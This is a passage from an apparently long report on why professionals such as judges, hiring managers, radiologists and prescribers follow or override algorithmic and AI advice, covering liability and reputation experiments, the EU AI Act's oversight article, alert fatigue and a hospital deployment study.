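The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked alike in its data. As with Ana and Ben in the first section, you couldn't tell from their override rates who was good at overriding. The judges seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the worse judges to demographic factors such as race.

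The worse judges also overreacted to striking cases. After hearing that a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became stricter with unrelated defendants. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate falling by up to about 12 percentage points over the following work periods. Angelova and colleagues detected no resulting improvement in misconduct.

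Different goals seem unlikely to explain the judges' poor overrides. The law in this city requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new crimes, and when they analyzed defendants separately by race, age and charge.

But these judges had little chance to gather information the tool didn't have. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A doctor who examines a patient has more information, so a hospital shouldn't expect 90% of its doctors to do worse than a tool just because 90% of these judges did.

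The estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to show who was in the best 10%, even with an average of about 600 cases each. That makes it hard to let only those judges override the algorithm and require everyone else to follow it. A pilot of a few months is even less likely to identify which staff override well.

### Hiring managers

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they preferred. The median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training, so the firms wanted people who would stay longer. With the test, the firms hired workers who stayed substantially longer than those hired without it.

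The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar test scores. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired workers who stayed longer.

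Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers, though they could check this only in the firms that recorded output per hour, which accounted for about a quarter of the hires. The data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks the same as one who ignored the test. The study also compares managers rather than single decisions, so some of the exceptions may have been excellent. To judge single overrides, someone has to review them case by case, as experts did in the Kenyan trial.

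### Ear specialists and a very accurate AI

In Yi and colleagues' study, three professors of otology and ten residents diagnosed 100 ear images twice, the second time three months later with the AI's answer on the screen. The clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 pairs of readings. On the second reading, clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 395 of those cases and rejected it in 104.

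| | Rejected the AI's answer | Correct after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 26 of 76 (34%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 30 of 187 (16%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 48 of 236 (20%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |
| All | 104 of 499 (21%) | 33 of 104 (31.7%) |

When clinicians accepted the AI's answer, they were right 96% of the time. They would also have done better overall by accepting it in all 104 cases where they rejected it. The published counts imply that the AI was right in 64 to 69 of those cases, about twice as many as the clinicians got right.

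These clinicians were considerably better than chance at telling good advice from bad. The same counts imply that the AI was right in about 90% of all 499 disagreements, so if the clinicians had stuck with their first answers in randomly chosen cases, they would have been right less than 10% of the time. Their actual rate was 31.7%. By the two measures from the first section, they corrected about 85% of their errors and kept about 70% of their correct judgements. These rates add up to roughly 155%, which is far above the 100% expected from guessing and also above the endoscopists' results.

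If the tool is right in nine out of ten disagreements, even a discerning professional will be wrong most of the times they reject its recommendation. The more accurate the tool is, the stronger a professional's reason for overriding it needs to be.

The exact rates deserve some caution because clinicians sometimes change their minds between two readings for no particular reason. In 33 cases, they first agreed with the AI on the correct diagnosis, then switched to a wrong one. They also worked from the same still image as the AI, with no patient to question or examine, so the study can't show how well they would use information the AI lacks.

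### Why people combine private information badly with advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which background information that the AI did not have made professional radiologists more accurate on average, but the AI's predictions did not. The researchers attribute the predictions' failure to improve accuracy to two errors, and the version they released in August 2026 reports the same findings.

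The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own information. The second error is known as correlation neglect. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having pneumonia, and after looking at the X-ray, the radiologist and the AI each put the chance at 75%, or odds of three to one. If these were independent pieces of evidence, the odds would multiply to nine to one, or 90%. But if both are responding to the same shadow on the X-ray, the AI's agreement adds almost nothing, and the chance is still about 75%. A radiologist who neglects this becomes far too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes correlation neglect in a general model of when AI assistance improves decisions and when it harms them.

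In later work on fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) attribute the underuse of AI predictions more to people's overconfidence in their own judgement than to a low opinion of the AI, which agrees with the evidence on self-reliance in the previous section. They recommend automating the cases in which the AI is confident and giving people the uncertain ones along with its prediction, although showing the prediction in those cases added negligible benefit. Many organisations can't follow this advice because a professional has to make the final decision in every case.

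Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, find that people tend to average their own estimate with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

Suppose a shop's buyer always averages the tool's sales forecast with her own. For one coat, the tool forecasts 100 sales and she guesses 140 without any special knowledge, so she settles on 120. For a second coat, the tool also forecasts 100, but she expects 160 because she knows a school has just ordered 60 extra, so she settles on 130. If the tool is right about everything except the missing order, her final estimate is 20 too high for the first coat and 30 too low for the second. Her weight of advice was 0.5 both times, when it should have been 1 for the first coat and 0 for the second.

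Balakrishnan and colleagues confirmed this habit in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products. The habit increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. The researchers then tried two remedies in separate experiments. When they told participants which factors the algorithm took into account, though not how it used them, error fell by 25%. When they steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to adjust the algorithm's figure, error fell by 34%. With the second remedy, the buyer would start from the tool's 100 for both coats, leave the first alone and add 60 to the second.

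This remedy is promising because it can reduce both underreliance and overreliance. People learn to override the tool when they have information it lacks and to follow it otherwise. It also takes little effort, since an organisation can list a tool's inputs on one page. The difficulty is that professionals have to recognise which of their beliefs are private information. The judges who gave weight to an out-of-state address may well have thought they had spotted something useful.

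There is some encouraging evidence from real work. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, describes a study by Grimon and Mills of child-protection workers who decided whether to send an investigator to a family. The workers knew that the algorithm had learned only from the family's background and that only they had the details of the call. They also received training on where they had the advantage over the algorithm. Their decisions improved when they worked with the tool, but managers had also encouraged them to consult it in team meetings, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

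## Blame, liability and professional standing

An override affects the professional who makes it, as well as the patient, the firm or the court. She is responsible for the result, and the penalty for a mistake may depend on whether she followed the tool or overrode it. She can therefore have a good reason to reject advice she believes is right.

### The four outcomes

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
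|---|---|---|
| She followed it | No harm. Colleagues may credit the tool rather than her. | Harm. She answers for it, but can point out that the tool misled her. |
| She overrode it | Harm. She answers for it, and the records may show that she rejected the right answer. | No harm. She gets the credit, if anyone notices. |

Only the harmful outcomes can lead to a lawsuit, but colleagues and managers can form an opinion of her in all four.

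A little arithmetic shows when self-protection and good decisions come apart. Suppose she thinks the advice has a probability *p* of being right. Call the blame for following wrong advice *F* and the blame for overriding right advice *O*. If colleagues think less of people who lean on the tool, following also costs her *R*, whether or not the advice is right. On average, following then costs her (1 − *p*)*F* + *R* and overriding costs her *pO*, so overriding is safer for her whenever

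*p* < (*F* + *R*) / (*F* + *O*)

If *F* and *O* are both 10 and *R* is zero, the threshold is 50%, and a professional is best off following any advice that is probably right. If *R* is 4, the threshold rises to 70%. A professional who is 65% sure that the tool is right protects herself by overriding it, even though following it would probably be better for the patient or customer. These numbers are invented, but experiments suggest which kind of blame is larger and whether *R* is above zero.

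### Radiologists who disagree with the AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether the jurors learned its error rate.

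In the brain case, about 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed. Jurors therefore judged the radiologist who missed a bleed more harshly for overriding a correct AI than for agreeing with a wrong one.

Fear of lawsuits should make radiologists more willing to accept an AI's alarms and more wary of its all-clears. Following a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary scan, which is much less likely to end in court than a missed bleed. A pilot that reports only an overall override rate would average these two effects together.

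Radiologists can't necessarily avoid the problem by ignoring the tool. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the patient's images, where a lawyer could presumably find them.

The order of work also matters to jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 participants in which the AI always flagged the scan correctly and the radiologist always missed the bleed. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that radiologists will go along with the AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that this will lead to anxiety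 and extra tests for patients.

### Physicians who accept or reject treatment advice

Lawyers had feared that a physician who accepted an AI's advice to depart from standard care might be taking a legal risk, because malpractice law tends to favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

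In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed experts carry great weight and no lay jury hears malpractice cases. The table groups both sets of results by the dose the patient received.

| Average rating by | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
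|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults (2020) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults (2023) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians (2023–24) | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults (2023) | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

For the same dose, every group rated the physician higher when the AI had agreed, although two of the German differences could easily be due to chance. No group rated physicians clearly lower for accepting unusual advice than for rejecting it. So these results, too, give little reason to think that malpractice law discourages physicians from following AI.

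The size of the effect is less certain. Agreement from the AI was worth about 1.2 points to American participants in 2020 but only about 0.4 in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues treat the second result as a replication, and the pattern is indeed the same, but a physician deciding how much legal protection the AI offers would care about the drop. (One possible reason is that people had become less impressed by AI, though the study can't show this.)

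In all these experiments, the patient has already been harmed. They leave out how likely the harm was, which matters at least as much to a physician's legal risk. Participants also read a short written scenario alone, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors.

Courts have not settled how liability applies to medical AI. Tacconelli and colleagues used invented cases because there were too few real negligence cases involving it, and AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* describes the legal questions as largely unanswered. Most malpractice cases settle privately and others take years, so clear rulings may be slow to arrive. Until then, professionals have to guess whether following or rejecting an AI recommendation is legally safer, and they may guess wrong.

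### Standing among colleagues, patients and managers

The evidence on reputation points more clearly towards resistance. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Yang, Dai and colleagues showed 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins one of three descriptions of a physician treating a patient with diabetes. On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 if the physician used no AI, 4.99 if the physician used generative AI only to check a decision, and 3.79 if the physician relied mainly on it. Presenting the AI as a check therefore removed slightly more than half of the penalty. The same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments, so they seem to have thought that it helps but that a good doctor shouldn't need it.

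Patients react in the same direction but less strongly. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,276 US adults saw advertisements for family doctors. On a five-point scale, willingness to book an appointment was 3.61 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.16 when the doctor used it for diagnosis, and 3.32 even when the doctor used it only for administration. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 1,030 adults, again found a penalty for using AI, which was larger among people under 45. The penalty may therefore persist as younger patients replace older ones, although the researchers had not planned the age comparison in advance.

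An advertisement gives people little else to judge a doctor by, though. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* describes focus groups in which patients mostly said that their opinion of their own physician would not change if the physician used AI, and some saw AI use as a sign of keeping up to date. A doctor with long-standing patients probably risks less by using AI than one trying to attract new patients.

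Office workers face a similar penalty. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, which *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes in detail. In the first, 497 people imagined using either generative AI or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace. In the second, 1,215 people read descriptions of employees and rated those who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got help from a colleague or no help.

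In the third experiment, people playing hiring managers earned more if they chose a candidate who performed well. Those who never used AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the fourth, the penalty disappeared when the job plainly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. The hiring result suggests that a professional's standing depends partly on whether her manager uses the tool, and an organisation can arrange for managers to use it before a pilot starts.

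Studies disagree about who is penalized most for using AI. Reviewers in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) rated an engineer's competence 9% lower for identical computer code when they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found no difference by age or gender.

Most of these studies concern generative AI that people chose to use. In a pilot, the employer installs the tool for everyone, so colleagues can't infer anything about a person's skill from her having it, though they might from how often she follows its recommendations.

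### When an evaluator can see who follows the AI

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether this changes what people do. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to classify images. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. An HR specialist would help decide which 30% to invite back at double the pay. The specialist saw only accuracy for some workers, but for others also saw how often they had changed their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation.

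Workers whose accuracy alone was visible switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases, compared with 26.2% for those whose reliance on the AI was also visible. Final accuracy was 79.1% in the first group and 76.4% in the second. The second group spent about two seconds longer on each first answer but got no more of them right. They were also no better at choosing when to switch, and most of the extra advice they turned down would have helped them.

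This result is striking because the workers had little reason to worry. They knew that the specialist had been told to judge candidates only on their expected accuracy in the same task, with the same AI. Almog told another group that he had also assured the specialist of their good track record, but this made no difference. When he let workers choose a trait to highlight in their public feedback, those whose feedback would also reveal their AI use were more than twice as likely as the others to choose confidence in their own judgement.

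Their fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, and tied each rater's pay to the accuracy of the person they were paired with. Following the AI three more times lowered a colleague's rating slightly more than giving one wrong answer did.

People running a pilot need a log to tell good overrides from bad ones, but that log also records adherence, the figure that made Almog's workers more reluctant. A pilot could therefore show lower adherence partly because staff know their adherence is being recorded.

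### Autonomy and the fear of replacement

Some professionals may resist even when nobody is watching, because they want to make their own decisions. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists this desire for agency as a separate cause of aversion, and gives the example of people who find their own way instead of using a navigation app.

Clinicians ask for control over how AI suggestions reach them. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026), 10 of 11 emergency and intensive care clinicians preferred an alert that let them opt in to the AI's suggestion over one that made them opt out. But the alerts were mock-ups, and the two versions also differed in wording.

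When clinicians say in interviews that they want to stay in control, it is hard to tell whether they value control for itself or want it because they will take the blame. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, studied NHS clinicians in simulated consultations with actors as patients. Both the clinicians and the actors expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened, and the researchers argue that this makes it crucial to preserve the clinician's autonomy.

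A deployment of chest X-ray software in the British health service suggests that the legal worry can fade. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports that liability was the radiologists' main ethical and legal concern beforehand. Some were at first wary of disagreeing with the software, which fits the mock-juror results, but they soon became comfortable overriding it. They pointed out that they could see the patient's history and earlier images, while the software could not. These accounts from a few radiologists don't show whether the overrides were right.

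Fear of replacement is a separate motive, and there is little evidence that it lowers use in pilots. Reif and colleagues' participants expected to look replaceable, but they were imagining the situation. Radiologists interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* wanted AI to work under human supervision, which could reflect concern for their jobs, their patients or both.

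A real power to override the tool should satisfy a professional who wants autonomy. A professional who dislikes monitoring should use the tool more if her manager can't see her log. Neither change would reassure someone who expects the pilot to end in job cuts. She might resist a good tool more than a bad one, because a good tool is a bigger threat to her job.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Providers have to supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to do certain things. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, these include:

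- remaining aware of automation bias
- interpreting the output correctly
- deciding not to use the system, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output
- interrupting the system, for instance with a stop button

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI embedded in regulated products, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Organisations must already support their staff's understanding of AI.

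Article 14 could help or hurt the individual overseer. It makes overriding a normal part of the job, which would make it harder for a manager to treat every override as disobedience. But it doesn't settle who is liable when the overseer is wrong, and someone who has been warned about automation bias may find it harder to argue afterwards that the system's output misled her. Lawton and colleagues call clinicians in this position "liability sinks" because they absorb blame for choices that developers and managers made earlier.

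A duty to oversee probably adds to the burden unless the overseer also gets the time and information to do it well. The endoscopists and judges in earlier sections had the power to override, and most of them used it poorly. Article 14 also contains a warning to overseers about relying too much on AI, but none about relying too little. A cautious professional could reasonably conclude that overriding is the safer way to show that she is paying attention.

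### Rules, indemnity and records

Two of the legal remedies have been tested, though only on mock jurors. One is to tell the court how often the AI is wrong. In Bernstein's study, when the AI and the radiologist had both missed a bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third once they knew how often the AI's all-clears are wrong. A hospital could measure this rate on its own patients in shadow mode. The other remedy is to have the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. This also gives the pilot the initial judgement it needs, but it takes time, and according to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether it would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. Neither experiment shows that these remedies would lead professionals to accept more good advice.

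Written rules on responsibility and indemnity (a promise by the employer or insurer to cover damages) are common proposals, but none of these experiments tested them. Their effect would depend on the details. In the example at the start of this section, *F* and *O* were 10, *R* was 4, and the professional protected herself by overriding any advice she thought less than 70% likely to be right. An indemnity that halved both kinds of blame, *F* and *O*, but left the reputational cost *R* unchanged would raise that threshold to 90%. If the employer instead protected only staff who follow the tool, *F* would fall to zero and the threshold to 40%, so she would be safer following some advice she believes is probably wrong. The real shifts would be smaller because professionals also care about their patients and customers. A sensible rule would protect any reasonable, documented decision, whether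 the professional followed the advice or overrode it.

Asking staff to record a reason for each override is also untested here. A good recorded reason could help in court and would show the developers what the tool is missing. But the requirement makes every override more work, including the correct ones, and some staff will follow bad advice to avoid the form. Extra steps like this don't stop determined professionals. Call workers in Allegheny County left about a third of flagged reports uninvestigated, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

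The best behavioural evidence supports keeping records of how often each professional follows the AI away from the people who decide on pay and contracts. A separate evaluation team could hold the logs and give managers only group results. The workers in Almog's study took more advice and were more accurate when their reliance stayed private, but they were no more selective, so some of the extra advice they took was wrong. They were also freelancers doing a half-hour task, and hospital staff may not believe a promise that their manager will never see the log.

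## Alerts, timing and extra work

A professional who thinks a tool is good and doesn't fear blame may still ignore most of its warnings. Most of the warnings may be false, or they may arrive after she has already acted. Persuading her to trust the tool would not fix either problem.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a hospital installs a tool that warns of a dangerous complication. The complication affects 2% of patients (its prevalence). The tool flags 85% of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and raises no alert for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Among 10,000 patients:

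- 200 have the complication. The tool flags 170 of them and misses 30.
- 9,800 do not have it. The tool flags 980 of them anyway.

Staff receive 1,150 alerts, of which only 170, or about 15%, are true. In general:

share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The share of true alerts is low mainly because the complication is rare. If half the patients in the developer's test data had it, about 89% of the same tool's alerts would be true. A hospital that has seen only the test results won't expect so many false alerts on its own wards, but it can measure the local share in shadow mode, before false alerts frustrate its nurses.

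A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 85% of the time, which makes the habit understandable, but she would miss all 170 patients the tool had correctly flagged. She would have to check about seven alerts to find one of them. That is clearly worthwhile if a check takes a minute and the complication can kill, but it may not be if each check takes half an hour away from other sick patients.

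### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to warnings after receiving many that were false or unimportant. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is overload, when people receive more warnings than they have time to sort. The other is desensitisation, when people respond less and less to a particular warning as it becomes familiar. Overload calls for sending fewer uninformative alerts, while desensitisation calls for retiring or redesigning old ones.

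One study examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they typically received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of visits a clinician handled made no clear difference, and responses to six newly launched reminders did not decline over time.

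These results favour overload over desensitisation as the explanation, although the researchers could not assign reminders at random. Desensitisation may still matter in other settings. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Override counts are an imperfect measure of alert fatigue. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Many recognised familiar alerts by their title or colour and dismissed them without reading them properly, yet often didn't feel fatigued by them. Some alerts they dismissed at once had still reminded them of something useful, so it would be wrong to count every override as a failed alert.

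*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. In some cases staff went beyond dismissing alerts and deliberately disabled the alarms, which also stops the true ones.

### Drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have used software that warns about risky prescriptions for much longer than they have used AI. Most of these systems apply fixed rules, so they provide little evidence about how staff respond to AI. But experts have reviewed a large number of cases in which staff overrode these warnings, and AI pilots rarely have comparable data.

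Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, studied two years of the most severe drug interaction alerts at a large teaching hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of these alerts, even though each override required a written reason and a password. Pharmacists then reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and saw no need to act on 96.8%.

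Two US studies had less reassuring results. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in primary care, where the system had already screened out many unimportant warnings. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about drugs that may be unsuitable for patients with poor kidney function.

| Alerts | Number | Overridden | Overrides reviewed | Judged appropriate |
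|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most severe interactions, Leuven | 38,409 | 88.2% | 14,320 | 96.8% |
| Interactions, primary care | 24,849 | 60% | 496 | 68.2% |
| Kidney-related, outpatients | 4,120 | 78.2% | 289 | 29.4% |

The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable. The Leuven pharmacists were deciding whether to contact the physician during normal work, while the outpatient reviewers checked medical records against set criteria. The primary care sample also came only from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Still, a high override rate doesn't prove that the alerts are bad. Prescribers rejected most of the kidney alerts, and the reviewers thought most of those rejections were mistakes.

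*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. For drug interaction alerts, reviewers judged from 0% to 95% of overrides appropriate. All five studies that looked for harm found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

One intensive care study in the same review is hard to explain by a general distrust of software. Clinicians there overrode 97% of kidney alerts but only 2% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. Reviewers judged 87.5% of the kidney overrides appropriate, but only 14% of the few overrides of the other kind. The clinicians seem to have judged the two types of alert separately, and mostly well. (The subject of an alert doesn't settle how people respond, though. In another intensive care study, they overrode 87% of the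 alerts about older patients.)

The Leuven data also show how false alerts can hide true ones. Half of the alerts warned that a patient was receiving two blood thinners. The software looked for both drugs within seven days either side of a prescription, so it raised an alert even when a physician had correctly stopped one drug before starting the other. Prescribers overrode 92% of these alerts, usually explaining that the patient was not taking both drugs at once. In 88 of the 8,159 overrides that pharmacists reviewed, prescribers had given this explanation but the patient was in fact prescribed both, with a high risk of major bleeding. Van De Sijpe and colleagues reasonably take this as a strong sign of alert fatigue.

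### Advice at the wrong moment

A correct alert is less useful if it comes late. Suppose a bank adviser tells a customer that her loan is approved, and then an alert appears that she may default. To act on it, the adviser would have to go back on a promise and might lose the customer.

Suppose acting on a correct warning prevents 100 units of harm, and reversing the decision causes 20 units of harm whether or not the warning is correct. Reversing is then worthwhile only if the warning has more than a 20% chance of being right. Before the conversation, a second look at the application might have caused only 5 units of harm, so a warning with a 15% chance of being right would have been worth following. The same adviser could therefore sensibly follow such a warning before the conversation and ignore it afterwards.

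Alerts can also come too early. The junior doctors in Newton and colleagues' study tended to dismiss alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify a new patient's home medications, a job that physicians share with pharmacists. Physicians saw the reminder if they started before the pharmacists had finished their part.

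The tools also take time to use. *Workload and workflow implications*, a review of decision tools in general practice, found 23 articles reporting that the tools changed the order in which clinicians did their tasks. In five, the tools affected the conversation with the patient so much that staff arranged follow-up appointments to avoid running late.

Software that helps endoscopists find growths during a colonoscopy avoids most of these problems. According to *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, its alerts appear in the endoscopist's field of view at the moment of decision. Few other tools can display advice in such a convenient place.

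### A chest-scan tool in Brisbane

In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) followed one tool from the year before its launch to the year after. A large public hospital in Brisbane had bought software that marks possible abnormalities on chest CT scans. Four radiologists had tried it in 2021 and informally reported good experiences.

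The researchers used the NASSS framework (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability). It sorts the influences on whether a new technology succeeds into the illness it addresses, the technology itself, its value, its intended users, their organisation, and outside conditions such as law and funding. Problems in these areas tend to make one another worse, so a technology can fail even when no single problem would have been enough to stop it.

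The researchers held 43 interviews with consultants, registrars (doctors training as radiologists) and radiographers (who take the scans), and counted the barriers and enablers mentioned. Because the number of interviews differed between phases, the table also gives averages.

| | Before launch | Eight-week rollout | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| Barriers (per interview) | 56 (3.5) | 55 (6.1) | 82 (4.6) |
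| Enablers (per interview) | 18 (1.1) | 14 (1.6) | 33 (1.8) |
| Largest group of barriers | Organisation (46%) | Technology (56%) | Technology (50%) |

Remarks about barriers were most frequent per interview during the rollout, although their total was highest in the final year. These counts give only a rough picture of how serious the barriers were.

Before the launch, one registrar thought it would be almost negligent not to look at the AI's findings, and consultants hoped the AI would ease the workload. After the launch, they had to report scans as usual and then scroll through a further set of images. The software circled harmless things, including faeces in the bowel. One consultant compared it to "the registrar with clever ideas, but they're all wrong". Another asked for a traffic-light system, which a deployment in Kenyan clinics has used.

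Timing was a problem too. A consultant described holding finished reports for a few hours before signing them, in case more AI images came through. The order of the images varied between scanners, and sometimes they didn't appear at all. Because of liability, radiologists felt obliged to review anything on the screen, which made the clutter harder to ignore.

The hospital had done little to prepare staff. A registrar recalled one meeting to announce the tool, and a radiographer said that most radiographers hadn't heard about it. Naicker and colleagues found that these first impressions lasted even after some of the technical faults had been fixed. If a pilot starts with a faulty version, its results may reflect those faults long after they are fixed.

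Some radiologists devised their own use for the tool, as a second check. They read the scan first, then looked at the AI's marks for anything they had missed. Two thirds of the enablers in the final year concerned the technology, largely because of this use. It preserves the radiologist's independent first judgement but adds a step to a job the tool was supposed to speed up. One consultant had usually written the report before looking at the marks and tended not to change it afterwards, in which case the check achieves little.

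The study covers one hospital and relies on what people said, without usage logs or a review of the scans, so it cannot show how often radiologists dismissed a correct mark. It does show that people who wanted a tool to work can end up ignoring it, for reasons that a pre-launch survey of attitudes to AI would have missed.

### What acute-care staff say about trust

In Darla and colleagues' survey of 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians in Atlanta, 79% agreed that understanding an AI's output increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. The gap suggests that many clinicians are open to trusting AI but haven't yet seen good reason to. The comparison is loose, because the two questions cover different things and both concern AI in general, which 35 of the 57 had never used in clinical practice. With so few respondents, the true figures could plausibly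 be anywhere from 67% to 88% for the first question and from 35% to 60% for the second.

These clinicians rated avoiding disruption to their work as the most important of six factors in introducing AI, slightly ahead of good patient outcomes. One nurse said in an interview that people would avoid a tool that made them click more. But of the 22 clinicians who had used AI at work, 12 named lack of trust as a barrier, 12 named insufficient training, and 7 named disruption. Bad timing and extra work explain a good part of resistance in hospitals, but these answers suggest that they don't explain all of it.

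Trust also depended on how ill the patient was. Three quarters of the clinicians would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient, but only 44% would for a critically ill one. Darla and colleagues suggest starting with less urgent cases, which would probably raise acceptance. But a pilot limited to stable patients would show little about how staff respond in an emergency.

### Higher thresholds and better filters

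The simplest way to reduce false alerts is to flag only patients with a higher predicted risk, but the tool then misses more of the patients who need help. In the example of 10,000 patients, suppose a higher threshold reduces sensitivity from 85% to 60% and raises specificity from 90% to 98%.

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 170 | 120 |
| False alerts | 980 | 196 |
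| Share of alerts that are true | 15% | 38% |
| Patients the tool misses | 30 | 80 |

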